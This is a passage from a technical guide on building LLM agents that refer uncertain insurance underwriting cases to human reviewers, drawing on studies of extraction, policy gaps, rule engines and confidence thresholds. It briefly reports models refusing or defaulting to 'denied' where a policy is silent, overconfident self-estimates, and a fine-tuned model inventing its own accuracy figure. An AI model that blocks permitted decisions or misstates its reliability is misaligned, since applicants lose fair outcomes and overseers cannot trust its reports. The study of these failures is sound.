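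A simple count is easier to check. Price and colleagues used a separate prompt to estimate how many experiments each paper should contain, based on its description of the methods. They compared this estimate with the number extracted and examined the 69 papers with the most important gaps by hand. This recovered 554 missed experiments, more than any of their other checks. Many of these had appeared only in figures. An insurer could similarly ask how many premises, vehicles and past claims a file mentions, and refer the case if the record contains fewer. However, in a random sample of 20 papers that had passed all the checks, the LLM had still missed 11 of 80 experiments.

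*RaV-IDP* (Jha, 2026) checks for lost content by rebuilding the original from the extracted data. For a table, the program draws a new table and always compares it with an image of the source, because an extraction compared with itself would match even if it were wrong. The comparison scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the true quality of the extracted tables. This method would suit a claims history, which often arrives as a table. It would work less well for a whole application, because a schema deliberately leaves out most of the text.

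### Recognising unfamiliar files

Software can also check how much a case differs from those the institution has handled before. It can represent each file as a list of numbers and measure its distance from past files, or it can look for unusual values in the extracted record. Price and colleagues flagged any target measurement more than three standard deviations from the average, along with experiments that differed sharply from others on similar metals.

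An unusual value can be correct. One flagged sample had stretched by 60.3% before breaking, while the average for comparable samples was 4.7%. The figure was correct, and an additional treatment explained the difference. For an insurer, a correct but extreme value may still justify a referral, since the people who wrote the policy may not have considered such a business.

Tests based on the whole document can miss the files they are meant to catch. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examined a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to train and test software that sorts documents by type. All the pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Programs trained on the page images alone lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources, and their ability to tell familiar documents from unfamiliar ones fell towards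 chance. Programs that used the text lost only 3 to 4 points.

The pages also contained misleading clues. Lawyers' identification codes appeared on 92% of them, and a program that used only features of these codes sorted 69% of the documents correctly. These were specialised classifiers, not LLM agents, but an insurer's test could also rely on a broker's letterhead instead of the business described beneath it. Designers should therefore try the test on files from brokers and lines of business that were not used to develop it.

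Even a good test of this kind will miss some cases. It may detect a new type of business or a new form, but a bakery's file with one sentence about scooter batteries looks much like any other bakery's file.

### When the output cannot be parsed

If a program cannot read the agent's output, the safest default is to refer the case to a human reviewer. Richardson and colleagues built their underwriting systems this way, so an unreadable reply never became an acceptance or a rejection.

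Dropping such cases or accepting partial records would be especially harmful because they tend to be the complicated ones. Price and colleagues found that unreadable replies occurred most often when the output was very long. Of 37 papers with unreadable replies, 33 contained usable experiments, about eight each, compared with about three each in the papers that the LLM processed successfully. In insurance, the equivalent might be an applicant with many premises or a long history of claims.

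Code can repair some formatting errors safely. When a reply used a slightly wrong field name, such as "Laser_PWR_Value" for "Laser_Power_Value", Price and colleagues matched it to the closest missing field and avoided a manual review. Asking the model to try again is riskier. Software libraries commonly return a faulty reply to the model with the error message, and if a list has too few items, the message repeats the requirement for more items. When Barali and Paudel did this with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the share of lists with too many items rose from 10.0% to 69.0%.

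A reply in the wrong format may also be a justified refusal. In all 40 trials of Usman's social media task, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to complete the required form and explained in prose why it could not do so honestly. A program that expects a completed form would treat this as a crash. If the system keeps asking until it gets a valid form, it may replace a correct warning with a guess, so it should pass the original reply to the reviewer instead. For the support ticket, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a short machine-readable message with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Designers could permit such a reply to any form.

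### Looking up a missing fact before referring the case

When a fact is missing, the agent can first search property records, public business descriptions or other sources, and refer the case only if the search fails. Richardson and colleagues at Brigham Young University tested this approach in their study of business owner policies.

The researchers used five applications for each of 127 types of business. One complied with the guidebook, one openly broke a rule, and one required the system to combine several facts. The other two each left out a decisive fact, which was available from a simulated outside source in one case and from no source in the other. Student reviewers checked the applications and the expected decisions, and the researchers removed the answers and scenario labels before testing.

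They compared three designs. The simplest gave one LLM the application and a fixed set of guidebook material in a single prompt. The next searched the guidebook for passages relevant to the business and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

In the last design, the three-agent pipeline, one agent judges whether the application clearly qualifies, clearly fails or is unclear. If it is unclear, a second agent works out what is missing, then searches the guidebook for a rule or the outside sources for a fact about the business. A third agent does any calculation the rule requires and returns the case for a final decision. If the decisive fact is still missing, the pipeline refers the case.

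The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes with GPT-5.2, the stronger of the two models tested.

| Application | Single prompt | Prompt with retrieval | Three-agent pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the guidebook | 96.9 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3 | 83.5 | 81.9 |
| Requires several facts to be combined | 70.1 | 66.1 | 78.0 |
| Decisive fact available from an outside source | 80.3 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
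| Decisive fact not available anywhere | 56.7 | 53.5 | 84.3 |

The largest difference is in the last row, which covers the cases that call for a referral. Retrieval alone did not help. It can supply the floor-area rule for groceries, but the system must still detect that the area is missing. The pipeline's extra caution did not affect compliant applications, and it accepted all 127.

The researchers illustrate the lookup with a market whose application mentions a grocery and café but gives no floor area. In one version, a property record shows that the business leases 8,000 square feet and, according to a public description, groceries take up a third of the premises. The agent calculates a grocery area of about 2,667 square feet, which is below the 5,000 limit, so it can accept the market if the other rules allow. In the other version, the search finds no area and the agent has to refer the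 case.

At the invented insurer, each successful lookup saves $20 and 20 minutes of a reviewer's time. If 600 applications a month lack a decisive fact and the agent finds it for 400 of them, the insurer saves $8,000 and about 133 hours a month. But property records can be out of date, and a search can return a different business with a similar name. If one in 20 of those lookups led to a wrong decision that a reviewer would have avoided, the 20 mistakes would cost $8,000 and cancel the financial saving. The agent should therefore record the source and date of every fact it looks up, and check that the name and address match the applicant's.

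The study's evidence for lookups is weaker than its evidence for referrals. Of the 127 cases with a recoverable fact, the pipeline got 112 right and the prompt with retrieval got 109. The single prompt, which had no access to the outside sources, still got 102 right. The makeup of the test set may explain why the scores were so close. Only 127 applications in the whole set should be accepted, and the set has 127 compliant applications, so the recoverable cases must all have called for rejection or referral. A system could correctly reject an application without finding the missing fact. The set apparently contained no case like the market in the example, where a lookup turns a referral into an acceptance.

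An LLM wrote the guidebook, and the applications and outside sources were also synthetic, so the study does not show how the pipeline handles poor scans, outdated records or sources that disagree. The pipeline's calculation step covers floor areas, staff numbers, revenue shares and shared premises. The researchers built these same calculations into the test cases, so the pipeline may do less well on others. They also did not test its stages separately, so its gain over the simpler designs could come from the search for missing facts, the calculation step or the repeated review.

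The pipeline averaged 4.72 seconds per application, compared with 1.64 for the single prompt. The extra three seconds matter little when a referral takes 20 minutes, but the researchers suggest reserving the full process for difficult cases.

### Why no schema is complete

The guidebook in the Brigham Young study listed the facts that mattered, so the agent could work out which one was missing, and nobody had to anticipate a fact like the scooter batteries. An experiment with lawyers suggests how much the people who write a schema are likely to overlook.

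In *Schematize* (Sawczyn, Binkowski et al., 2026), seven Polish legal experts planned research on court judgments about drug offences, medical errors and violations of personal rights. For each subject, three experts independently listed the questions that the extracted data should answer, stopping when they thought they had exhausted the topic. They averaged about 29 questions each, and one expert's questions covered, on average, only 53.8% of another's.

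The figure is not an estimate for underwriting, because a research topic is more open-ended than an insurance decision, and an insurer can start its schema with the facts its written rules mention. The study also covered only one country's law, and it used an LLM to judge whether one set of questions covered another, without checking its judgments against human ones. Still, although each expert had tried to be exhaustive, a colleague with the same brief wanted many facts that the expert had not listed. An insurer that asks a single underwriter to design its schema should expect gaps, and would do better to have several underwriters write separate lists and then combine them.

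Sawczyn and colleagues also built an LLM-based system that asks an expert clarifying questions, drafts a schema, criticises the draft and tests it on real documents. With GPT-5.4, the resulting schemas covered 79.4% of the experts' questions. Schemas written from a single prompt covered 36.3%, or 64.3% when the prompt included the answers to the clarifying questions. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking the experts what they wanted, and even the best schemas left out about a fifth of their questions.

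When a model tests a draft schema on real documents, it can also remove useful fields. The smallest GPT model in the study tended to drop fields that the document it was reading didn't mention, and its final schema for drug offences covered only 1.9% of the experts' questions. A designer who refines a schema on sample files should let the model propose new fields but require a person to approve every deletion.

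Some gaps in a schema appear only when it is used. Price and colleagues began with a sample of papers and a review by a specialist, but in the first full extraction they still found details of less common processes that the schema had no field for. They added the fields and ran the extraction again. An insurer can also add a field when the same kind of fact keeps causing referrals because it has no field. But even with a field for stored batteries, the agent cannot decide the bakery's case unless the policy has a rule about them.

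## Detecting cases the policy does not settle

If the agent records the scooter batteries in the bakery's storeroom but the insurer's policy has no rule about them, the case is a policy gap. An LLM that has to apply the policy may still return a decision and even cite a clause for it.

### Silence, conflict and open-ended words

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the written policies in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. It found 17 places where a competent employee could defend more than one action, 15 of them in the airline's policy.

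Some cases are unsettled because the policy has no rule for them. The airline prohibits changes to a basic economy flight but has no rule on cancelling the flight and booking another, which has the same effect. Gaps can also occur at the edge of a rule. If an insurer has one rule for bakeries with up to 10 employees and another for those with more than 11, neither rule covers a bakery with exactly 11.

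Clauses can also conflict. If one clause accepts any bakery with sales under $1 million and another declines any business that fries food, a small doughnut shop falls under both. A subtler problem is when each rule is clear but the policy doesn't state whether a customer may use one and then the other. The airline lets basic economy passengers upgrade their cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights, but it doesn't state whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change a flight.

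Other gaps come from open-ended words such as "reasonable" or "adequate". Snell, a US insurance dispute, depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT what the word meant. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this assumes the word has one correct meaning here and that the model can supply it. Most critics dispute only the second assumption, but a better model doesn't help if the first is false.

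Models fill these policy gaps differently. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such a gap, and Cao examined four attempts at each by three models. GPT-5 most often looked for a workaround, Kimi K2 tended to refuse, and Mistral Large 3 was the least consistent. The models succeeded in 37% of these attempts, compared with 51% on other tasks, but success meant reading the policy the same way as the person who wrote the answer key.

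*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) found similar disagreement over Amazon's real returns policy, which requires items to be in "unused condition". Four models often resolved identical requests differently, although answers varied less between runs of the same model than between models. An agent that gives the same answer every time may therefore just be repeating one reading of an unclear clause. Extraverted and neurotic simulated customers also got better outcomes than agreeable ones. An insurer would not want an applicant's tone to affect how an agent interprets "adequate".

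People disagree about such cases too. When two annotators listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the return requests, their lists differed substantially. Referring a policy gap gives the choice to someone with the authority to make it, but two reviewers may choose differently.

### Telling a gap from a surprising answer

A policy can settle a case it never mentions. Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026), in *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, describe a life-insurance claim for a driver who died in a crash with a blood alcohol level above the legal limit. The contracts in their test require payment on death unless an exclusion applies. Most have no exclusion for alcohol, so the standard death benefit remains payable.

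The same kind of reasoning determines whether the bakery's batteries create a gap. If the policy accepts every bakery that meets a complete list of conditions, this bakery qualifies, even if an underwriter dislikes the batteries. If the list contains only the usual conditions, the policy leaves the case open. An insurer should therefore state in the policy whether each list is complete, since neither an LLM nor a programmer can tell from the list alone.

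*PolicyBank* (2026) uses "policy gap" more broadly, for any difference between the written rules and what the organisation actually requires. That would include a clear rule that gives an unwanted result. Such cases need a different reason code from cases the policy does not settle, because the reviewer may have no authority to depart from a clear rule, and the person who maintains the policy needs to change it. If the policy does not settle the case, the reviewer has to choose an outcome.

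Cao's criteria for reviewing an agent's failures can help separate the two. The reviewer checks whether the agent relied on a specific clause, whether that clause is really silent or ambiguous, and whether a competent person could defend the same decision. A designer could adapt this by having the agent write the best argument for accepting and the best for declining, each citing a clause, and referring the case if both arguments hold up. The insurer would need to test this on old cases first, because an LLM can write a plausible argument for almost anything.

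### Letting the LLM judge or compiling the policy

In the simpler of two designs, the LLM reads the policy and the facts, then returns a decision. In the other, people and LLMs translate the policy into formal rules beforehand. For each case, an LLM answers factual questions, and code applies the rules to the answers.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) compared the designs at the technology company Fujitsu by checking five confidentiality agreements against 95 company guidelines, for a total of 475 decisions. With GPT-4.1, the compiled version got 93.4% of decisions right and a direct prompt got 75.8%. A program that always answered "compliant" would have scored 86.5%. The direct prompt scored lower than that mainly because it marked acceptable terms as non-compliant. Over ten runs, the compiled version was right every time on 92.1% of decisions, compared with 69.1% for the direct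 prompt.

The researchers raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, nearly half of the total gain, by adding a more explicit version of each rule to the prompt. This step did not require code, so an insurer that prefers to let an LLM make the judgment can still benefit from rewriting its policy.

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), a study from IBM, shows that compiling helps less when the hard part is deciding whether somebody's conduct broke the rules, because the LLM has to do that in both designs. On workplace conduct rules, four models scored between 93% and 97% with or without compiling. On airline baggage fees, compiling raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 38% to 100%. Stronger models have since overtaken the ones used in these studies, so the gains may now be smaller.

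Compiling a policy into code can also hide a gap in the policy. Writing the code requires choosing one reading of an unclear clause, perhaps by turning "adequate ventilation" into a number of air changes an hour. The code then applies that reading to every application. If an LLM chose the reading and nobody checked it, the insurer has a new rule that no underwriter approved, and the problem is harder to notice because the code applies the rule consistently.

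A rule engine can instead reveal the gap by returning every outcome the rules allow. Nair and colleagues used one that found two or three permitted fees for 94 of 300 baggage questions, because the policy didn't settle which of a passenger's bags travelled free. The researchers had the program choose the lowest fee. An insurer could refer such cases to a human reviewer until it adopts its own rule for choosing between the outcomes.

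### Rules with three values

An ordinary program treats a condition as true or false, but a program that refers cases also needs a third value, unknown. Suppose the policy is to accept a bakery that has sprinklers or a masonry building and decline one that has neither. The table gives the result for each combination.

| | Masonry: true | Masonry: false | Masonry: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sprinklers: true** | Accept | Accept | Accept |
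| **Sprinklers: false** | Accept | Decline | Refer |
| **Sprinklers: unknown** | Accept | Refer | Refer |

If the bakery has sprinklers, the agent can accept it without knowing what the building is made of. If it has none, the outcome depends on the construction, so the agent refers the case if the construction is unknown. When a rule requires both conditions, the agent can decide the case if either one is false, but refers it if one is true and the other is unknown.

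The third value also works for open-ended words. Suppose the policy is to decline businesses that use solvents without adequate ventilation, and nobody has defined "adequate". The program can mark adequate ventilation as unknown for every applicant. A bakery that uses no solvents still passes, while a furniture restorer that uses them goes to a reviewer, so the insurer pays for human judgement only when the undefined word affects the decision.

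Evaluating one clause at a time can cause unnecessary referrals. If one clause accepts small bakeries in masonry buildings and another accepts small bakeries in all other buildings, every small bakery is accepted, whatever the building's construction. But if the construction is unknown, each clause returns "unknown", and so does the combination. Trying each permitted value in turn, as with missing facts, avoids this mistake.

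Rule engines differ in how they handle missing facts. The logic that Nair and colleagues use can apply default assumptions and return the most likely outcome. This may suit a traveller who wants an estimate of a baggage fee, but in a regulated decision it would replace a referral with a guess. A designer should therefore check how an engine treats missing facts before buying it.

### When no matching rule means a decline

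Many programs end with a default instruction that applies when no other rule does. For example, an insurer's program may accept applicants who match an acceptance rule and decline everyone else. If no acceptance rule covers a grocer that rents its kitchen to a delivery-only restaurant at night, the program will decline it, even though no underwriter decided to refuse such businesses. The log will show an ordinary decline and no error.

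Suppose 50 of the invented insurer's 10,000 monthly applications match no rule, and an underwriter would have accepted 30 of them. Declining all 50 by default would produce 30 wrong declines, which would cost $12,000. Referring all 50 would cost $1,000 and take about 17 hours. If a person already reads every decline, these cases do reach a reviewer, but as proposed declines, which suggests that the policy has settled them. They need their own reason code, such as "no rule matched".

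Writing separate rules for accepting and for declining lets the program detect cases the policy does not settle. The program decides only when rules of exactly one kind match. It should refer the case if neither kind matches, because the policy does not cover it, or if both match, because the policy's clauses conflict. Mridul and colleagues built their benchmark similarly. For each scenario, one query finds the contracts that cover it and another finds those that deny it. They label any contract that appears in neither result "not applicable".

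LLMs can answer "denied" when a policy does not address a case, even if the code sets no such default. Mridul and colleagues gave three models ten synthetic life-insurance contracts and 58 scenarios, for 580 judgements per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 88% right, ChatGPT-5.3 73% and Gemini 3 65%. The most common mistake, 207 of the 430 errors, was to answer "denied" when the correct label was "not applicable". One contract, for example, had no clause about borrowing against the policy, and all three models treated the absence as a refusal.

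Part of this is a difference in labels, since a policyholder whose contract has no loan clause may get no loan whether the answer is "denied" or "not applicable". The researchers describe the models as following a different decision logic. But the models also answered "covered" in 126 cases that were not applicable, so caution alone doesn't explain the errors. The label matters for an insurer's agent because "denied" ends the case, while "not applicable" can send it to a person.

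### Exceptions to exceptions

This section covers nested exceptions because an agent may misread them and decide with confidence. They are not gaps in the policy, since a careful reader can work out the answer. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this. All three work for Aethis, which sells the rule engine that the paper compares with LLMs.

One of their tests uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. In code, this becomes a single condition:

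(500 hours and a licence) or (aged 60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

Any one of the three parts is enough. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours in all three attempts, as if the exemption for experience depended on age. It got seven of 68 such scenarios wrong, all by rejecting people who qualified. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced these errors to four, but the model then approved 20 people who did not qualify.

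The researchers largely concede that newer models no longer make most of these mistakes. By April, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 right, partly closing the gap even though its model name had not changed. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 each answered all 74 construction-insurance scenarios correctly. The researchers accept that their original insurance test no longer separates the engine from the strongest models. They also withdrew an earlier claim about GPT-5.4's reasoning settings, which they could not reproduce.

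They then wrote 20 harder scenarios about construction insurance. The policy wording never covers the cost of repairing a defective part. It covers other property that the defect damages, but not property that workers damage in order to reach the defect. On projects worth at least £100 million, it also covers this access damage, with further exceptions for faulty designs.

| Configuration | Correct out of 20 |
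|---|---|
| Aethis rule engine | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, default setting | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 |

Three of the four model configurations wrongly granted cover in the same scenario, a claim for access damage on a £200 million project. The policy does not cover the claim because the damage did not result from the failure of the defective part. The rule for large projects appears to restore cover for access damage, but it applies only to claims that meet that earlier condition. The policy therefore settles the case, even though the result looks odd.

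The engine's perfect score is weak evidence in its favour. The same team wrote the scenarios, the answers and the engine's rules, and no construction-insurance specialist checked them. All the systems received the facts in structured fields, so the test did not measure extraction errors. The models could answer only true or false, so the test does not show whether they would have referred the difficult case. GPT-5.4 also got that case right once it was set to reason before answering, which takes much less work than building a new rule engine.

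Better evidence for the engine comes from a test on questions written by other people. Simpson and colleagues used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracting the facts. This combination got 94.8% right and beat all three models overall, most clearly on rules with several parts. On six randomly chosen tasks, mostly simple classification, its lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

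### Whether an LLM can tell that it should refer

A designer could skip the formal rules and offer the LLM "refer" as an answer. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes something close to this at the Austrian bank Erste. An LLM extracted 36 rules from the bank's corporate lending policy. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked 11 real loan applications against each rule, 396 checks in all.

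| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception (a permitted departure that staff must document) | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

The checker found 11 of the 13 exceptions the bank already knew about, as well as some its staff had overlooked. For one of the other two, it detected the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the exception. For the other, the application listed covenants, the conditions a borrower must keep to, and the model could not determine whether they belonged to the new loan or an old one. It should have referred this kind of uncertainty to a person, but it raised no flag.

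Only two of the 396 checks, about 0.5%, led to a request for manual review. One concerned an upfront equity requirement, and the other an unclear rule on capital and cash flow. This doesn't show that the policy was clear in the other 394, because nobody had established which checks involved a gap. The 25 verdicts of missing information came mainly from references to documents the checker didn't have. An agent that has only part of a policy can see a gap where another document contains the rule.

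The checker also tended to raise too many flags. It gave 106 verdicts other than "compliant", almost ten per application, though some repeat the same problem under related rules. If any one of them triggered a referral, the bank would probably refer nearly every loan.

Another option is to ask several models and refer the case when they disagree, but the life-insurance results are discouraging. The three models gave the same answer in 316 of the 580 cases, and 33 of those answers were wrong. An insurer that decided only the unanimous cases would have referred 46% of the total and still been wrong in about 10% of the cases it decided, compared with 12% for Claude alone with no referrals.

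Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether LLMs can tell which rules code can check. For example, a firm might have to disclose any material conflict of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Four models classified 832 such conditions as mechanical or as needing judgement. On clear examples they agreed almost perfectly, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. On conditions taken from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, the scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

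Shared mistakes are harder to detect than disagreement. On 73 conditions for a credit agent already in use, all four models tended to label judgements as mechanical. They all labelled 41 of the conditions mechanical, but seven of those needed judgement. One rule in this set forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer gave it explicitly. Checking this appears to require only a lookup in the consent field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the check would only confirm the agent's own account.

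Rhodes therefore tested the checks themselves. A program could approve a check only if the check relied on data the agent could not write, changing that data could change the result, and rewording the record generally did not change it. A missing field or a failed check led to a referral. This method approved 20 conditions, three of which still needed judgement, so it was hardly more accurate than unanimity and automated half as many conditions.

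The models in the study are old, the credit agent's rules are few, and an LLM supplied the reference labels for the regulatory texts. When a person labelled 53 whole rules instead, the models again agreed poorly, but this time all leaned towards caution. The results still give an insurer good reason to have people decide, before launch, which conditions may be left to code. Because an insurer writes its own underwriting policy, it can do this once for each version instead of having a model choose in every case.

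### Finding gaps before launch

Cao's audit offers a way to do this reading. For each clause, the auditor asks whether it covers the situation at all, whether it handles borderline cases, whether it combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on something unstated. For example, a clause that accepts bakeries "with adequate fire protection" relies on a standard that the policy never gives. An LLM can suggest possible problems, as one did for Cao, but a person should judge them.

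Reading the policy finds gaps that test cases miss. All 17 of Cao's gaps came from the text alone, and only five affected a task that an agent had failed. Both gaps in the retailer's policy were harmless because the retailer's software blocked further changes once an order's status changed. The airline's software did not check eligibility for cancellations or compensation, so the agent's reading of the policy determined the outcome.

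Simpson and colleagues describe tests that can preserve the results of such an audit. Specialists write sample cases whose expected answer is eligible, ineligible or undetermined, and the engine must pass them again whenever its rules change. An insurer could add the bakery with the batteries as an undetermined case. If a later version of the rules accepts or declines it, somebody has closed the gap, either deliberately or by accident.

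When an insurer finds a gap in its policy, it should change the policy as well as decide the case. τ³-bench, the next version of the airline test, revised individual tasks but left the policy unchanged. As a result, it allows one passenger to upgrade in order to change a flight and refuses another under the same clause. Two underwriters could easily reach opposite decisions about two bakeries that store batteries, and adding one sentence to the policy would prevent this.

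## Setting the confidence threshold for referral

The agent can get a case wrong even when the record is complete, the policy settles the case, and no rule reserves it for a person. For example, it might overlook that half of a 12,000-square-foot market exceeds the policy's limit for a grocery. To choose which of these cases to refer, the insurer needs to estimate the probability that the agent is right and compare it with a threshold. The threshold can be derived in a few lines of algebra, but a reliable estimate is much harder to get.

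### When a referral is worth its cost

Call the probability that the agent is right p. If the agent decides the case, the invented insurer's expected loss is (1 − p) × $400. If the insurer refers it to a reviewer who always finds the right answer, it pays $20. Referral is cheaper when

20 < (1 − p) × 400, or p < 1 − 20/400 = 0.95.

A decision with a 97% chance of being right has an expected loss of $12, so the agent should make it. At 90% the expected loss is $40, so the insurer should pay for the referral.

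C. K. Chow analysed this choice for pattern recognition in 1970, and researchers call it the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. If a referral costs a fraction c of what a mistake costs, the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no when it is below c, and refers anything in between. For the insurer, c is 0.05, so the threshold for answering yes is 0.95. Probabilities of 0.96 and 0.99 lead to the same action, so the estimate needs to be accurate near 0.95 but can be rough elsewhere.

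The $400 is an average, and the threshold should reflect the cost of a mistake in each case. The threshold is 0.80 if a mistake on a small policy costs $100, and 0.995 if a mistake on a large one costs $4,000. A single threshold of 0.95 would refer too many small cases and too few large ones. The $20 is also a simplification, because it leaves out the added delay as the review queue grows.

### When reviewers miss errors

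Now suppose reviewers correct only a share d of the agent's errors, the catch rate. A referral then costs $20 plus the expected loss from errors that get past the reviewer, which is (1 − p) × (1 − d) × $400. It is cheaper than an automated decision when

p < 1 − 20/(d × 400).

If reviewers catch half the errors, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If they catch 25%, it falls to 0.80, and if they catch only 5%, it falls to zero, so no referral is worthwhile.

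Cases between 0.90 and 0.95 are just as risky under the lower threshold. A case at 0.92 has an expected cost of $32 if the agent decides it, $36 if it goes to a reviewer who catches half the errors, and $20 if it goes to one who catches them all. The insurer automates this case only because its reviewers miss half the errors, so improving its review may be the better option.

If reviewers also overturn a share h of the agent's correct decisions, a referral is worthwhile when p < (d − 0.05)/(d + h). With d at 0.5 and h at 0.02, the threshold falls further, to about 0.87.

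*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a related rule for an LLM that can pass a task to a stronger model. With the insurer's figures, the threshold is q − 20/400, where q is the recipient's chance of being right. This matches the formula above when the recipient ignores the agent's answer and starts afresh, because d is then q and h is 1 − q. If such a reviewer is right 97% of the time, the threshold is 0.92. Shaikh assumes that q is the same for every case. However, a file that confuses the agent may also confuse the reviewer, so the insurer should measure the catch rate on the kinds of cases it refers.

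### Residual error and the automated share

Suppose rules have already sent 1,800 of the month's 10,000 applications to reviewers, as in the earlier example, and the agent is perfectly calibrated on the other 8,200. Its confidence is 0.99 for 5,000 of them, 0.97 for 1,500, 0.92 for 1,000, 0.80 for 500 and 0.60 for 200. In each row of the table, the agent decides every case at or above the given confidence. The costs include referrals and uncorrected mistakes.

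| Lowest confidence at which the agent decides | Automated share of the 8,200 | Residual error | Monthly cost if reviewers catch every error | Monthly cost if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.0% | $84,000 | $145,000 |
| 0.97 | 79% | 1.5% | $72,000 | $124,000 |
| 0.92 | 91% | 2.3% | $84,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.80 | 98% | 3.4% | $114,000 | $130,000 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 4.3% | $142,000 | $142,000 |

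The lowest cost in each cost column is at the threshold given by the formula, which is 0.95 with perfect reviewers and 0.90 with reviewers who catch half the errors. With the weaker reviewers, referring every case with confidence below 0.99 costs more than referring none.

The insurer could use past cases with known answers to plot residual error against the automated share. The curve rises as the agent takes on less certain cases. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, a similar curve of accuracy against the share of rejected cases helps people quickly choose a new threshold when costs change.

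The shape of the curve depends on how well confidence ranks the cases. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. If the agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, the insurer's residual error would stay at about 4.3% however many cases it referred.

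Calibration determines where on the curve a given threshold falls. If the agent overstates its chance of being right by five points in every case, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.90. The insurer can correct this steady bias by comparing stated confidence with results on past cases. But such a correction can't separate right decisions from wrong ones that have the same score.

Chow's analysis assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are significantly wrong, which is the usual problem with LLMs.

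### Leaving the choice to the model

A designer could skip the explicit threshold and ask the model whether to decide or refer. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this on eight models from four families, using datasets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a lender would approve a loan, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a secondary check.

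Each prompt included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, such as lenders' 91% approval rate for applicants with a credit score above 700. The LLM made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or refer the case. The researchers varied the accuracy figure to find the level at which each LLM referred half its cases, which they call its implicit threshold.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would refer more than half its cases even if its predictions were always right. Model size did not explain the differences. The smaller Qwen3.5 model had a lower threshold than the larger one (56% compared with 81%), but GPT-5-nano had a much higher threshold than the larger GPT-5-mini (91% compared with 53%). An insurer that replaced one model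 with another could see its referral rate change sharply even if both were equally accurate.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's referrals to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type, or 66%. Averages hid some of the error. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and as much as 27 points too high on some comments.

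Next, they tried to move two models towards a confidence threshold of 75%, which is the right threshold when a mistake is four times as bad as a referral. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model correctly chose between acting and referring.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
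| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of a referral. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film data, which was not used in training.

A real loan file does not include a figure for how likely the agent is to be right. When the researchers left this figure out, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84% across all the cost ratios tested. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At the four-to-one ratio, where the decision depended most on the exact figure, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

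Fine-tuning therefore taught the model a calculation that a line of code can do without error. It is simpler to have code compare the probability with the threshold and to focus on estimating the probability. The models in the study are also small or old by current standards, so their thresholds are weak evidence about newer models.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest confidence estimate to obtain is one included in the model's response, which requires no access to the model's internals and no extra runs. This estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate, and its quality varies greatly between models.

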